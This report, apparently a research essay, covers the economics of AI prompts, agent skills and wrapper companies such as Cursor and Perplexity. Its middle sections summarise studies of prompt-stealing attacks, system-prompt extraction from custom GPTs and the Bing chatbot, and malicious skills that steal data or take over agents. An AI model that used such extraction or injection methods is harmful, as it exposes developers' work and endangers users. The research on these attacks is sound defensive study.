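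Anyone can publish a skill. *SkillsBench* (2026) counted 2,014,000, of which 1,773,213 came from marketplaces and 234,896 directly from GitHub and similar sources. The first day with at least 100 new skills was October 16, 2025. Some skills are counted more than once because the researchers removed duplicates within each source but not between sources. They could copy the files of only 767,430 skills, partly because many of the others pointed to deleted or private repositories.

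*Context Matters* (March 2026), a security study, found a much smaller number, 238,180 unique skills, across three marketplaces (ClawHub, Skills.sh and SkillDirectory) and GitHub. It also found 21,800 skills that a marketplace still listed but that had disappeared from the repositories. Neither total is a good measure of how many skills people use, and the abandoned listings suggest that many publishers treated a skill as a brief experiment.

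Charging for skills is rare. The large registries offer them free, and users can read the instructions before installing them. Arrow's paradox doesn't arise when skills are free. Free distribution is also close to what Arrow thought best for information that already exists, since an extra copy costs almost nothing and charging for it only keeps people from using it. Publishers can still profit indirectly. For example, a database company may give away a skill that teaches agents to use its database because this can bring it more business.

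Installing a free skill is still risky, because an agent may run whatever scripts come in the folder. *SkillProbe* (2026) cites an audit of 31,132 skills in which 26.1% had at least one security vulnerability, and those with executable scripts were 2.12 times as likely to have one. A vulnerability can be an honest mistake, so not all the vulnerable skills are necessarily malicious. A follow-up that tested the behavior of 98,380 skills identified attackers who steal data and others who take control of the agent. ClawHub now scans skills after people publish them.

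*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a research survey, describes marketplaces that review and rank skills using the combined experience of many users. If a business grows up around skills, it will more likely charge for vetting them or helping users find the right one than for their text.

### Prompt writing as a job

A customer who can't judge a finished prompt can instead pay someone to write one and ask for changes until it works. PromptBase once charged its usual 20% on custom prompts and later opened a lower-fee marketplace for hiring freelancers, according to its announcement. A rival, The Promptists, launched in April 2026 with more than 3,000 registered freelancers who make images and video, according to TechIntelPro's *The Promptists Launches Specialist Marketplace for AI Prompt Artists* (2026). We can learn from registrations how many people want this work, but much less about how many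 customers there are.

For a while, employers seemed to want prompt writers on staff. *Algorithm Whisperers* names Anthropic, Boston Children's Hospital and the London law firm Mishcon de Reya among the early ones. A year after ChatGPT's launch, *Hard Numbers* (Nover) reported that companies were paying up to $200,000 for full-time "prompt engineering" roles. In May 2025, *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing* (Fore, *Fortune*) cited the same salary but described the job as already obsolete.

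Interest had peaked much earlier. AlgeriaTech's *The Rise and Fall of the Hottest Job Title in Tech* reports that searches for "prompt engineer" reached 144 per million in April 2023 and then fell to between 20 and 30. An executive at the job site Indeed described postings as minimal. In a Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers, prompt engineer came second to last among the new roles that companies planned to add. Jared Spataro, a Microsoft marketing executive, attributed the decline to newer models coping better with imprecise prompts. He is probably right about everyday use, though Tursio's trouble with GPT-4.1 shows that a newer model can need more exact instructions.

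The size of the decline is uncertain. Recrew's *Recruiting Prompt Engineers in 2026* (2026) estimates that postings for standalone prompt engineering jobs have dropped around 40% from their 2023 peak, but gives little basis for the figure. The AI Market Pulse, a small job-data site, examined 1,969 AI postings and found that dedicated prompt engineer roles were down 23% from 2025, while "AI engineer" roles that listed the skill were up 45%. Thorndike (2026), in *Is Prompt Engineering a Real Career in 2026?*, argues that the role has grown and split up instead of vanishing. Thorndike runs a community for prompt engineers and has an interest in the answer, but the disagreement is largely about whether to count the job title or the skill.

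The wage figures are less reliable. Coursera quotes an average of $62,977 a year from ZipRecruiter and a range of $105,000 to $170,000 from Glassdoor. The gap is so large that the two sites are probably counting different jobs under one name. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), which draws on more than a billion job advertisements, finds that the wage premium for AI skills is still rising. That premium covers AI skills of every kind, so it is weak evidence that employers pay extra for prompt writing.

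Demand has risen for people who fit AI products to a particular customer. LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution* tracks job listings that mention forward-deployed engineers, who do this work alongside the customer's staff. There were roughly 300 such listings through 2022 and 2023, and more than 5,000 by early 2026. Writing prompts is presumably a small part of the job. Recrew describes similar work for former prompt engineers, who now define what a correct output must include, decide what data a model's tools receive and return, and write automatic tests that catch a prompt when it stops working. Most of this work depends on one company's data and its idea of a right answer, which is probably why companies hire people to do it instead of buying it on a marketplace.

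## Can a prompt or configuration be kept from copiers?

A competitor can reconstruct a secret prompt from its outputs, or the text itself can leak through a trick or its owner's mistake. Researchers have measured reconstruction since 2023 and disagree about how well it works. Leaks happen even to large companies. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its harness and one of its most popular products.

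### From a picture back to its prompt

An image prompt usually starts with a subject, such as a treehouse in a forest, followed by modifiers that set the style, such as "diffuse lighting", "digital painting" or an artist's name. Shen and colleagues, who did the first large study of this kind of copying, collected 61,467 prompts with their pictures from Lexica, a public gallery. On average, the subject took up less than a quarter of the prompt, and about 11 modifiers made up the rest. When the researchers removed the modifiers from a prompt for an ornate treasure chest, the generator drew a plain one.

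Their software had one part that described the subject and another that picked modifiers from a list of 7,672. For pictures it hadn't seen before, it wrote prompts that scored 0.70 for similarity in meaning to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. CLIP Interrogator, a free tool that people already used for this, scored 0.52. Two people rated how closely the copied pictures resembled the originals, using only ten target pictures, and the average was 4.45 out of 5, compared with 2.95 for the free tool. When the subject was changed in two of the copied prompts, from a city to a village, for example, the style seemed to carry over.

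In *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested a new prompt-stealing method on listings from PromptBase and a similar site. It improved on the success rate of the best earlier method by 25.0%.

### One sample answer

Businesses have more use for text prompts, and *PRSA* tested how well software can reconstruct them. The researchers bought 360 prompts on PromptBase, half for GPT-3.5 and half for GPT-4, in 18 categories including email, advertising and code. The software had only each prompt's category and one example input with its output, which any visitor to the site can see.

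A copy counted as a success if its outputs were close enough to the original's in meaning, sentence structure and overall form. The software successfully copied 31.7% of the GPT-3.5 prompts and 46.1% of the GPT-4 prompts, compared with 8.3% and 17.8% for the best earlier methods. Each success cost 1% to 2% of the average prompt price for GPT-3.5 prompts and about 12% for GPT-4 prompts.

The researchers also tested the software on 100 popular custom GPTs whose makers all claimed to have added instructions against revealing the prompt. It succeeded with 52. One was Math, which has had over a million conversations. Its copied prompt revealed a hidden joke, in which typing 4 in calculator mode starts a story told in text art. Math's developers confirmed that the copy was correct.

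These rates probably overstate how much of a good business prompt a copier gets. The tests used only two inputs per copy, with three outputs per input. That is enough to tell whether a copy writes the same kind of email, but not whether a copied contract-review prompt misses one unusual clause in fifty. The method can also fail when the answer depends mostly on what the user typed rather than on the prompt.

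On the other hand, the tests used models that are now old. Three of the four methods rely on a language model to infer the prompt, and all three did much better with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. Today's models would presumably do even better.

### Why the studies disagree

In *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy*, Deng, Li and colleagues argue that earlier studies of image prompts measured the wrong thing, because the usual scores mostly compare what two pictures show. A watercolor of a robot and a photograph of one can therefore look like a fairly good match. They added a style score, which responds to color, texture and artistic manner, and retested eight methods on 1,000 pictures from Lexica.

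Shen's software did no better on style than general tools such as GPT-4o, which anyone can ask to describe a picture. It recovered more of the original wording, but the extra words had little effect on the image. Only one of the eight methods clearly beat the general tools. It needs access to the image generator's internals and more than 2,000 queries per prompt, which cost over $12. The average prompt sells for $3.99, so buying one would be cheaper.

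They also changed the subject and checked whether the style stayed the same. This test matters more commercially because most prompts on sale are templates.

| Method | Style score, original subject | Style score, new subject | Cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP (image captioning) | 0.22 | 0.02–0.03 | under 1 cent |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.38–0.40 | 4 cents |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.50 | 0.41–0.43 | 49 cents |
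| Shen and colleagues' software | 0.46 | 0.22–0.27 | under 1 cent |
| PromptThief (Deng and colleagues) | 0.63 | 0.51–0.53 | 27 cents |

Shen's software lost about half its style score when the subject changed, which suggests that the two examples in the original paper were lucky ones. (Deng and colleagues are unfair to it in one respect. They write that it recovers only 9.88% of modifiers, but in Shen's paper that figure is the share of all known modifiers that appear more than ten times in the data.)

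The word "fallacy" in the title refers to how researchers had scored the copies, and it doesn't mean that prompts are safe. Deng's group built PromptThief to fix the weaknesses it found, and the new tool keeps most of the style when the subject changes. On prompts from commercial marketplaces, PromptThief scored 0.59 for style, compared with 0.39 for Shen's software. It still misses detail, and in realistic photographs it tends to replace a careful description of the light with something like "cinematic lighting". Training it cost $357, so a copier who would otherwise pay $3.99 per prompt breaks even after about 96 prompts. Zhao's method and the more recent *PROVE* (2026) need no training.

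*Prompt and Circumstances* (Trinh, Seidenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports the most reassuring results for sellers. The researchers asked 230 people to write their guesses at the prompts behind pictures. Half of the 200 prompts were real ones from the site PromptHero, and the researchers assembled the other half from simple subjects, such as a cat or an astronaut, and standard modifiers. They generated 50 pictures from each guess and 200 from each original, and counted a guess as successful only if a statistical test couldn't distinguish the two sets.

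About 7% of people's guesses at the prompts were hits on a measure of what the pictures mean. On a measure of visual detail, the hit rate was 22.9% for the assembled prompts and 9.8% for the real ones. People usually got the subject right and the style wrong. Trinh and colleagues report that merging these guesses with CLIP Interrogator's didn't help, and the hit rate for visual detail on the assembled prompts fell from 22.9% to 18.6%.

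Trinh's group concludes that prompts are fairly resistant to copying, which seems too broad. The participants had one try per picture, and many had little experience with image generators, while someone copying for money could compare results and try again. The merged prompts were also limited to 25 words. The average prompt in Shen's collection is 237 characters, or roughly 40 words, so the limit probably cut out some of the style.

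Much of the disagreement comes from the standard each group set. The subject of a picture is easy to name because it is in plain view, but the style is harder to identify because different combinations of modifiers can produce similar pictures and the generator adds randomness. Text prompts are probably easier to copy than image styles, since a reader can see an email's tone, length and layout. How close a copy must be also depends on the customer. A designer who wants a particular illustrator's look for a whole series will notice a weak copy, but someone who needs one cheerful icon may be satisfied with GPT-4o's description.

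### Prompts that leak

A copier may not need to reconstruct anything if the application will reveal its system prompt. In February 2023, days after Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu got it to print its instructions, including its internal name, Sydney. Users have since posted what appear to be the system prompts of many major chatbots and coding assistants. Application makers often respond by telling the model to keep its prompt secret, which is easy but unreliable. *PRSA* also tested an older technique that tries to trick the application into printing its prompt, which worked on 31% of the same 100 custom GPTs.

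Some companies no longer keep their prompts secret. Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude apps since 2024, and xAI posted those of its Grok chatbot in 2025. Both companies own the models behind their apps, so a competitor who copies the prompts still doesn't have the product. The maker of a wrapper has more to lose if its prompts are copied, since its rivals can rent the same model.

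### The Claude Code exposure

Claude Code runs on the customer's own computer, so Anthropic has to send the program to every user. Software companies usually scramble such code to make it hard to read. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic posted version 2.1.88 on npm, a public site for distributing software. That version included a source map, a file that can be used to turn the scrambled code back into readable code. Security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed it on March 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026).

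The file exposed about 512,000 lines of code in some 1,900 files, including features that Anthropic hadn't released, but no model weights. It also exposed system prompts, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake* (2026). Anthropic blamed a packaging mistake, denied that it was a security breach and said that no sensitive customer data was involved. It withdrew the version, but by then people had copied the code more than 40,000 times on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

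An early version of Claude Code had already exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026).

Engineers quickly began studying how the harness works. The most visible result was a "clean-room" version in the programming languages Python and Rust, whose programmers wrote new code to do the same job instead of reusing Anthropic's. Botmonster Tech's *The Claude Code source leak* (2026) calls it the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history, but Botmonster Tech is a technology blog and the claim is hard to check. VentureBeat described the leak as a blueprint for competitors such as the coding company Cursor. It is unknown whether any large competitor used it, and one that did would have little reason to admit it.

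The leak was probably worth less to rivals than its size suggests. They already had working harnesses, including several free ones that can run Claude. They could still learn something from Claude Code, which had usually been the best harness for Claude in Li and colleagues' tests. But they could copy the code faster than they could learn why Anthropic's engineers had made each choice, and they would need that knowledge to keep the copy working with the next model.

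It is harder to say whether Claude Code lost customers. At the time of the leak, its revenue was running at $2.5 billion a year, more than double the rate at the start of 2026, and businesses accounted for 80% of it. The earlier exposure, in February 2025, hadn't stopped it from growing, although the product was new then and there was less to copy. The effect of the second exposure is unclear because Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 combines Claude Code with everything else, and the months before the leak with the months after.

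The leak will probably do Anthropic little damage, because a programmer who switches to the free rewrite and keeps using Claude still pays Anthropic for every token. Anthropic loses that income only if the programmer also changes models, which was possible before the leak. If a wrapper's maker had exposed its whole harness, customers could have used the copy and paid the model's owner directly, and the wrapper's maker would have received nothing from them.

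### Defenses and their costs

Sellers can make their samples harder to copy from by obscuring part of the text. In the *PRSA* tests, obscuring half of a sample reduced the copies' similarity in meaning and sentence structure by more than 20%, but samples became unpleasant to read once more than 30% of the text was obscured. The sample is also the seller's advertisement, so obscuring it drives away honest buyers along with copiers.

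Shen and colleagues tried to protect pictures by making small changes to them that confuse copying software. The changes worked well in their first tests, but the seller needs to know a lot about the copier's software, and a copier who adapts can undo part of the effect. Deng's group tested its own version of this defense against PromptThief, whose style score fell only from 0.63 to 0.61 and returned to 0.63 after the researchers retrained it on protected pictures.

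PromptBase responded to Shen's findings by giving sellers an editor for adding visible watermarks to their samples. Zhao and colleagues found that their method still worked on pictures with text watermarks, random noise or a puzzle effect.

Another approach is to prove copying after it happens. A hidden watermark in text prompts didn't survive in the PRSA tests, because the copies produced similar answers in different words. Deng's group had more success with images and recommends this defense. Its detector was right 89% of the time on images made with PromptThief's copies. But when the researchers trained PromptThief to avoid the watermark, accuracy fell to between 61% and 71%, where guessing would give 50%. That is too weak to support an accusation. Even a reliable detector would only help a seller who had a legal claim.

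A company can also lose its customers' trust by hiding its defenses. Clubic's *Du code secret et des marqueurs cachés* (2026) reports that from April 2026 Claude Code added invisible markers to some users' requests to identify people who reached it through Chinese intermediaries or rival AI companies. The markers were meant to protect access to Claude, and Anthropic's release notes didn't mention them. A researcher had found them by the start of July. About a week later, *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code* (Hale, 2026) reported that China was telling users to uninstall the program and accusing it of tracking their locations. Anthropic said the code was necessary for security.

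### What secrecy is worth

A rival with an optimizer and scored examples can write an equally good prompt for about ten dollars, so it won't pay more than that to steal one. Secrecy can therefore be worth little to most sellers, however well they hide the text. Sellers whose prompts already go for only $4 are slightly worse off if a copy costs 27 cents.

Secrecy is worth more when the secret is expensive to recreate and customers never receive it. Customers do receive a harness that runs on their own computers, and scrambling its code only slows down a determined reader. A company can keep the same logic on its own servers if it is willing to run that part itself and its customers are willing to send it their files. The scored examples are easier to protect. In the contract-review application, the lawyers' corrections and the contracts on which earlier versions failed never have to leave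 the company, and the application's answers reveal little about them. They also help the company write the next prompt when a new model breaks the old one.

A business can rely on secrets, but a prompt is a poor choice of secret. Keeping it private is still worth doing, because it takes almost no effort or money and may delay a rival for a few weeks. An investor should nevertheless value the company as if the prompt were already public.

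## What happens to companies built on someone else's model?

A wrapper has to assume that rivals can match its prompts. It also has two problems that most software companies never faced. It pays the model's owner every time a customer uses the product, and the model's owner can start selling a similar product itself. Wrappers have still grown very fast. The coding assistant Cursor went from about $1 million in annual revenue to several billion in roughly two and a half years, and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, bought it in 2026 for $60 billion. Months before that deal, Cursor was spending $1.23 on direct costs for every dollar of revenue.

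### Paying for every use

Ordinary software costs a lot to write and little to run, so most of what each new customer pays is gross profit. *有用户，有收入，AI 应用却不是好生意* ("Users and revenue, but AI apps aren't a good business"; 祝, 2026) describes the opposite experience at Kuse, an AI workspace for documents. Early in 2026 Kuse was gaining ten thousand or more users a day, and its founder, Wu Xiankun, was trying hard to slow that growth. Every new user got trial credits worth several dollars, and Kuse had to pay model and cloud companies as users spent them. Even paying users brought in little more than they cost. After repeated price changes, Kuse got its gross margin slightly above zero.

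Kuse had no outside investors to fund continued growth at a loss, and Wu doubted that investors would help, since growth mostly meant paying suppliers more.

Application companies struggle to raise prices when rivals rent the same models, and a supplier without close competitors can keep its price high. The video model Seedance 2.0 was so far ahead of its competitors that even large buyers got almost no discount on its price of 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per second of video. Applications normally kept a gross margin of about 30% on paying users, but in the two months after the model's release they competed for customers with subsidies, and almost none made a gross profit once free trials and marketing are counted.

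The revenue is also less dependable than it looks. Private companies usually report annualized revenue, which is a recent month's sales multiplied by 12. The payments company Stripe found that 100 leading AI companies took a median of 24 months to reach $5 million by this measure, compared with 37 months for leading subscription software companies in 2018. But one investor said that some founders multiply their best single day by 365. The same investor said that about 95% of a typical software company's paying customers pay again the next month, and that the renewal rate for AI coding plans is far lower.

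### How thin are the margins?

Most of the figures that cover many firms come from investors. Bessemer, an American venture capital firm, studied 20 fast-growing AI companies, many of which had approached or passed $100 million in annualized revenue in their first year of sales. ICONIQ, which also invests in software companies, surveys executives. Its *2026 State of AI* reports on its January survey. SaaStr, a media and events business for software founders, published more of the numbers and covered a later ICONIQ report from the same year.

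| Collected by | Companies or products | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Bessemer | 20 fast-growing AI companies | about 25% |
| ICONIQ | AI products, 2024 | 41% |
| ICONIQ | AI products, expected for 2026 | about 52% |
| ICONIQ | Companies that only build applications | 45% |
| ICONIQ | Companies that also work on models | 53% |
| ICONIQ, later report | Applications, projected for 2027 | 60% |

Mature cloud software usually has a gross margin of around 70%. Bessemer and ICONIQ both profit if people believe that AI companies will reach that level, so Bessemer's low figure is more convincing because it goes against its interest. Bessemer's sample, unlike ICONIQ's, was chosen for extraordinarily fast growth, which often means the companies were giving a lot away. ICONIQ's figures for 2026 and 2027 are executives' forecasts, and executives tend to be hopeful about their own companies.

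Margins are probably rising. Inference gets cheaper every year, and companies increasingly send easy requests to small models and only hard ones to frontier models. SaaStr attributes a 14-point improvement over two years to these changes and to revenue growth, not to pricing power. But every rival can buy the same cheaper inference, so competition may force companies to pass much of the saving on to customers. Inference also rises from 20% to 23% of total spending as AI products grow, whereas a normal software company expects to spend a smaller share on running its product as it gains customers.

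Figma, a listed company that makes design software, had a gross margin of about 92% that fell to 86% over 2025. Fortune (2026) attributed the decline to the cost of running AI features at scale. Figma can afford this because people already paid for the rest of its product. A company that sells only the AI features starts near the bottom of the table above.

### Perplexity's 60%

Accounting choices can change a margin by more than any of these trends. Perplexity, an AI search engine, reported a gross margin of about 60% for 2024. According to The Information, as cited by 祝, the company had recorded about $33 million of computing and network costs as research and development, most of it spent on serving free and trial users. If Perplexity had counted the $33 million as a cost of sales, its gross margin would have been negative.

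Those facts put a limit on Perplexity's revenue. A 60% margin means that gross profit was 60% of revenue, and subtracting $33 million turned it negative, so revenue must have been below $55 million. Suppose it was $40 million, a figure chosen only for illustration:

| | Free users counted as research | Free users counted as a cost of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $40 million | $40 million |
| Cost of sales | $16 million | $49 million |
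| Gross profit | $24 million | −$9 million |
| Gross margin | 60% | about −23% |

The company's total loss is identical in both columns, and so is the cash it needs.

Companies have a decent argument for leaving free users out of the cost of sales. If many free users later subscribe, running the model for them is a kind of advertising, and an investor who wants to know whether subscriptions are priced above cost should look only at paying users. The argument is weaker if few of them subscribe, because those who never pay add to costs with every question. Calling this spending research is harder to justify, because answering a free user's question about the weather doesn't improve the product much.

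Cursor is also among the startups that record part of their inference spending as marketing, according to The Information's *The Nuances of Cursor's Gross Margin*. Its reported gross margin was −23% for the quarter ending in January 2026, and about −31% with free users included. Perplexity's bad margin in 2024 didn't stop it from growing, and it has since passed $500 million in annualized revenue. But a buyer or investor comparing two wrappers' margins should first check where each one records the cost of serving free users.

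### When the next model does the job

A high margin doesn't protect a company if customers stop needing its product. One of the founders 祝 interviewed sold a tool that wrote academic papers. In 2023 each paper cost the company 0.1 to 0.2 yuan to generate, and it charged about 70 yuan. Revenue that year was about 10 million yuan, and about half was net profit. The founder remembers a hotel receptionist, a university student, who recognized the company's name after using the tool for a graduation thesis.

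Growth stopped in 2024. The company added slide-making and a detector for AI-written text, but neither helped. By 2025 the chatbots Kimi and DeepSeek could write long documents more cheaply or for free, and the tool's revenue fell from tens of thousands of yuan a day to a few hundred, and then to zero. Its gross margin had been above 99%, counting only inference costs. Customers had been paying for something that models couldn't yet do easily from a chat window.

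Other writing tools changed course in time. Jasper, one of the best known when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, moved to marketing software for businesses, and Copy.ai connected its product to its clients' sales processes and customer records.

The programmer Zhang Jiayuan launched Devv, a search engine for programmers, in November 2023. It found answers in sources such as GitHub and cited them. He expected to spend one or two years on search before moving on to writing code and then to full automation. The search stage lasted only about half a year, because programmers went straight to automated coding with new Claude models and tools such as Cursor. He moved to a product that built applications from plain-language descriptions, but it reached the market after many similar ones, and he stopped expanding it in mid-2025.

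Investors sometimes give up on a company while its customers are still renewing. A startup that turned plain-language requests into automated workflows raised more than $1 million in December 2025, a month before agent skills became popular. At its peak it earned several hundred thousand dollars a month and 70% to 80% of its customers renewed, but investors had decided that skills would replace workflows, and the founder couldn't raise another round.

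The venture capital firm a16z published several lists of the 50 leading consumer AI applications between 2023 and 2025, and only 14 companies appeared on all of them. That is a lot of turnover for two or three years, though a company can drop off such a list and still do good business.

Model owners also have reasons to compete with their customers deliberately. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argues that as models become more alike, developers can't recover training costs by selling API access alone, so they turn to applications. Developers know before anyone else what their next model will be able to do, and they can see from API traffic which uses are growing. Figma had deepened its partnership with Anthropic when an Anthropic executive resigned from Figma's board and Anthropic launched Claude Design, a product in Figma's market.

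### Cursor and its suppliers

Cursor started as a modified version of Microsoft's free code editor. Its maker, Anysphere, put AI features at the center of the editor and let programmers choose among models from different developers. A great many people switched to it.

| Date | Annualized revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $100 million | Asplund |
| Around June 2025 | $500 million | Newcomer |
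| November 2025 | $1 billion | The Information |
| February 2026 | $2 billion | The Decoder |
| End of April 2026 | $3 billion | The Decoder |
| May 2026 | $4 billion | Sacra |

These figures come from Asplund's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, the newsletter Newcomer, The Information, The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*, and Sacra, for which Asplund writes. Sacra's figure is an estimate, and a one-month jump of a billion dollars is steep even for Cursor, so the last row deserves some caution.

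Cursor's main suppliers, OpenAI and Anthropic, also became its competitors. OpenAI was an early investor in Anysphere, Cursor's maker, and had once tried to buy it. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, and after it released its Opus 4.5 model that November, Claude Code overtook Cursor in annualized revenue. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had annualized revenue of $1 billion in January 2026. Cursor had been designed for programmers who edit code with an AI's help, while the new agents did whole jobs by themselves. Speak, which makes a language-tutoring app, told Forbes that its 50 engineers mostly used Claude Code and still used Cursor to help review changes, but less and less. According to Asplund, Cursor declared a state of emergency.

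A supplier that competes with its customer has a large cost advantage. Suppose a programmer pays $60 a month for a subscription and uses tokens that would cost $100 through the API. If Cursor pays the full API price, it loses $40. Anthropic spends about 15 cents on serving tokens per dollar of revenue, so the same usage might cost it $15, leaving $45 of the subscription. The 15 cents is an average over everything Anthropic sells, and big customers like Cursor presumably negotiate discounts, which would narrow the gap. Anthropic also gives up revenue when its machines are full, because it can't sell those tokens to anyone else.

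In this example, Anthropic would earn more from the programmer who uses Cursor, about $85 of gross profit on $100 of tokens. But it still has a reason to want the programmer in Claude Code, because Cursor can send next month's requests to OpenAI or to its own model, while a programmer who works in Claude Code will mostly keep using Claude.

Cursor's revenue still quadrupled in the half year after Claude Code overtook it, if Sacra's estimate is right. Competition from its suppliers seems to have hurt Cursor's margins and its position as the leader much more than its sales. That is partly because the whole market was expanding, which lets a company grow very fast even as it loses market share.

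### Training its own model

Cursor began training its own models so that it could buy fewer tokens from other companies. In November 2025 it released Composer, a coding model trained on data from its own users. This data is hard for outsiders to get because it records which suggestions programmers kept and which they changed. Later Composer models start from Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi models, which saves Cursor much of the expense of initial training.

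According to The Next Web (2026), Cursor had a slight gross profit by April 2026, thanks to Composer and cheaper outside models. Such a change can happen quickly, but going further is difficult. At a margin of −23%, each $100 of revenue comes with $123 of direct costs. If all of that were inference and Cursor's own model did the same work for a quarter of the price, Cursor could break even by moving only about 25% of the work to it. To reach the 70% margin of ordinary cloud software, it would have to move all the work. It would then no longer offer Claude or GPT, and the choice of models was one of the main reasons customers came.

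The gain in gross margin also leaves out the cost of training, which companies count as research. A firm that trains its own model trades a cost that grows with usage for a fixed one, which it has to pay again when rivals' models improve. Cursor had billions in revenue to spread that cost over, but a company like Kuse doesn't and would probably do better to host an open-weight model largely unchanged.

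ICONIQ's figures fit this, with margins of 53% for companies that work on both models and applications and 45% for those that only build applications. The gap is small, though, and it could exist because richer companies can afford to train models, not because training models raises margins. Alongside these figures, SaaStr advises founders to compete on what they build on top of models instead. That may still be good advice for a small company, despite the lower margin for application-only companies.

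Cursor's mix of customers also mattered. By April, large businesses accounted for about 60% of its sales. According to Sacra, Cursor made a gross profit on those accounts but still lost money on individual programmers. The individuals who cost more than their flat fee are likely to be those who run agents all day. Businesses can agree to pay by usage, and more than 3,000 customers were paying Cursor at least $100,000 a year.

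### The sale to SpaceX

In March 2026 investors disagreed about what would become of Cursor. According to Fortune (2026), some saw a stock market listing as the only natural outcome, which would have required Cursor to earn much more on each customer. Others expected a giant company to buy it. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) reported that on April 21 SpaceX announced a deal giving it the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year, or to pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work. SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's AI company xAI in February, had many chips but no leading coding product, while Cursor had such a product and needed chips to train Composer. SpaceX went ahead with the purchase in June, two trading days after its own stock market listing, and completed it on August 14.

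The price is the best evidence that a wrapper can be very valuable, but it should be discounted somewhat. *SpaceX x Cursor*, Granda's (2026) analyst note for the data company PitchBook, put it at 30 times Cursor's annualized revenue at the time of the April deal. By June it was 15 times, on Sacra's estimate of revenue. SpaceX also paid in its own shares, which Morningstar's *SpaceX* judged overvalued. It estimated their fair value at $62, while the market price implied something like Morningstar's best case of $154 to $169. On that view, Cursor's owners received stock worth perhaps $22 billion to $25 billion, which is still a very large sum for a company that had only just stopped losing money on its sales.

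Granda also thought that SpaceX was buying Cursor's model, user data and route to customers as well as the application. He expected the deal to depend on whether the two companies could train a leading coding model. He thought Cursor's strongest moat was the freedom to choose any model, and warned that a sale to a company with its own models would endanger it.

It is difficult to tell how Cursor has done since, because SpaceX's results don't show its share separately. SpaceX's AI division made $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as in the second, but Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, notes that this includes money from leasing computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

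### The cutoff that didn't happen

Granda's warning came true in August, though the threat came from a supplier, not the new owner. On August 28 OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop providing models to Cursor on November 12. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership, according to *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow the terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. Until November 12, OpenAI would also withhold new models from Cursor, including the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra.

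This is an example of supplier power. Cursor's product had not changed, but its customers were about to lose models that many of them relied on. Yet Cursor was better placed than most wrappers. Programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by entering their own API keys and paying OpenAI directly. Cursor also already offered Grok 4.5, a model it had built with SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). Within hours of the announcement, a co-founder of Anthropic said it would increase the computing power behind Claude in Cursor, according to Euronext. Anthropic competes with Cursor through Claude Code, but it also rents computing power from SpaceX and had reason to welcome OpenAI's customers.

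The cutoff never took place. OpenAI extended the deadline when November 12 arrived, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*; Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models*). SpaceX had just renamed Cursor "Grok Build". The product now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and the deal adds stronger protections around how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI's August statement didn't mention that it sells a rival product, but the new terms are consistent with its stated fear that its outputs would be misused. OpenAI presumably wanted the sales as well.

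Smaller companies have less to bargain with. In 2025, Anthropic restricted the access that Windsurf, another coding tool, had to Claude. Windsurf had annualized revenue of $82 million that July, when Google hired away its team and Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, bought what remained. It isn't clear how much the restriction contributed to the breakup, since buyers had been interested in Windsurf anyway. But Windsurf was too small to have data centers to offer Anthropic or a large model of its own to fall back on.

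### Are wrappers doomed?

The record doesn't support a general prediction that wrappers will fail. Perplexity, Cognition and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs have each passed $500 million in annualized revenue, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. Perplexity and Cognition grew largely on other companies' models. ElevenLabs develops its own voice models, so it is only partly a counterexample. The failures mostly involve products that did one thing a model couldn't yet do well, such as writing a long paper or finding a cited answer about code.

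The evidence is weaker for the opposite claim, that applications have won. Anthropic and OpenAI take 89% of the roughly $80 billion in annualized revenue earned by 34 leading AI startups. The other 32 share roughly $9 billion. If their gross margins are around 45%, they keep about $4 billion before paying their staff, and much of the rest goes to model and cloud companies. According to Hwang, The Information's count of these startups' revenue covers model developers and application companies but leaves out large public companies such as Google and Microsoft, as well as cloud startups that rent out chips.

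However, the 89% doesn't cleanly separate models from applications, because ChatGPT and Claude Code are applications too. The two leaders earn a good part of their revenue by selling finished products to people who never use an API. Applications may well earn a large share of the money, but that money is going to the model owners. An independent company has to compete for the rest against firms that pay less for the same tokens.

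In China, startups are already losing ground to large companies in ordinary office work. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance all launched office agents in 2026. Traffic to 17 such products tripled between March and June, and two-thirds of the increase went to those three companies' products. An investor told 祝 that fewer than ten remained of the dozens of startups in the field at the start of the year. Tencent gives each free user credits worth about 25 yuan a month, which would come to 25 million yuan a month with a million daily users. Few startups can afford that.

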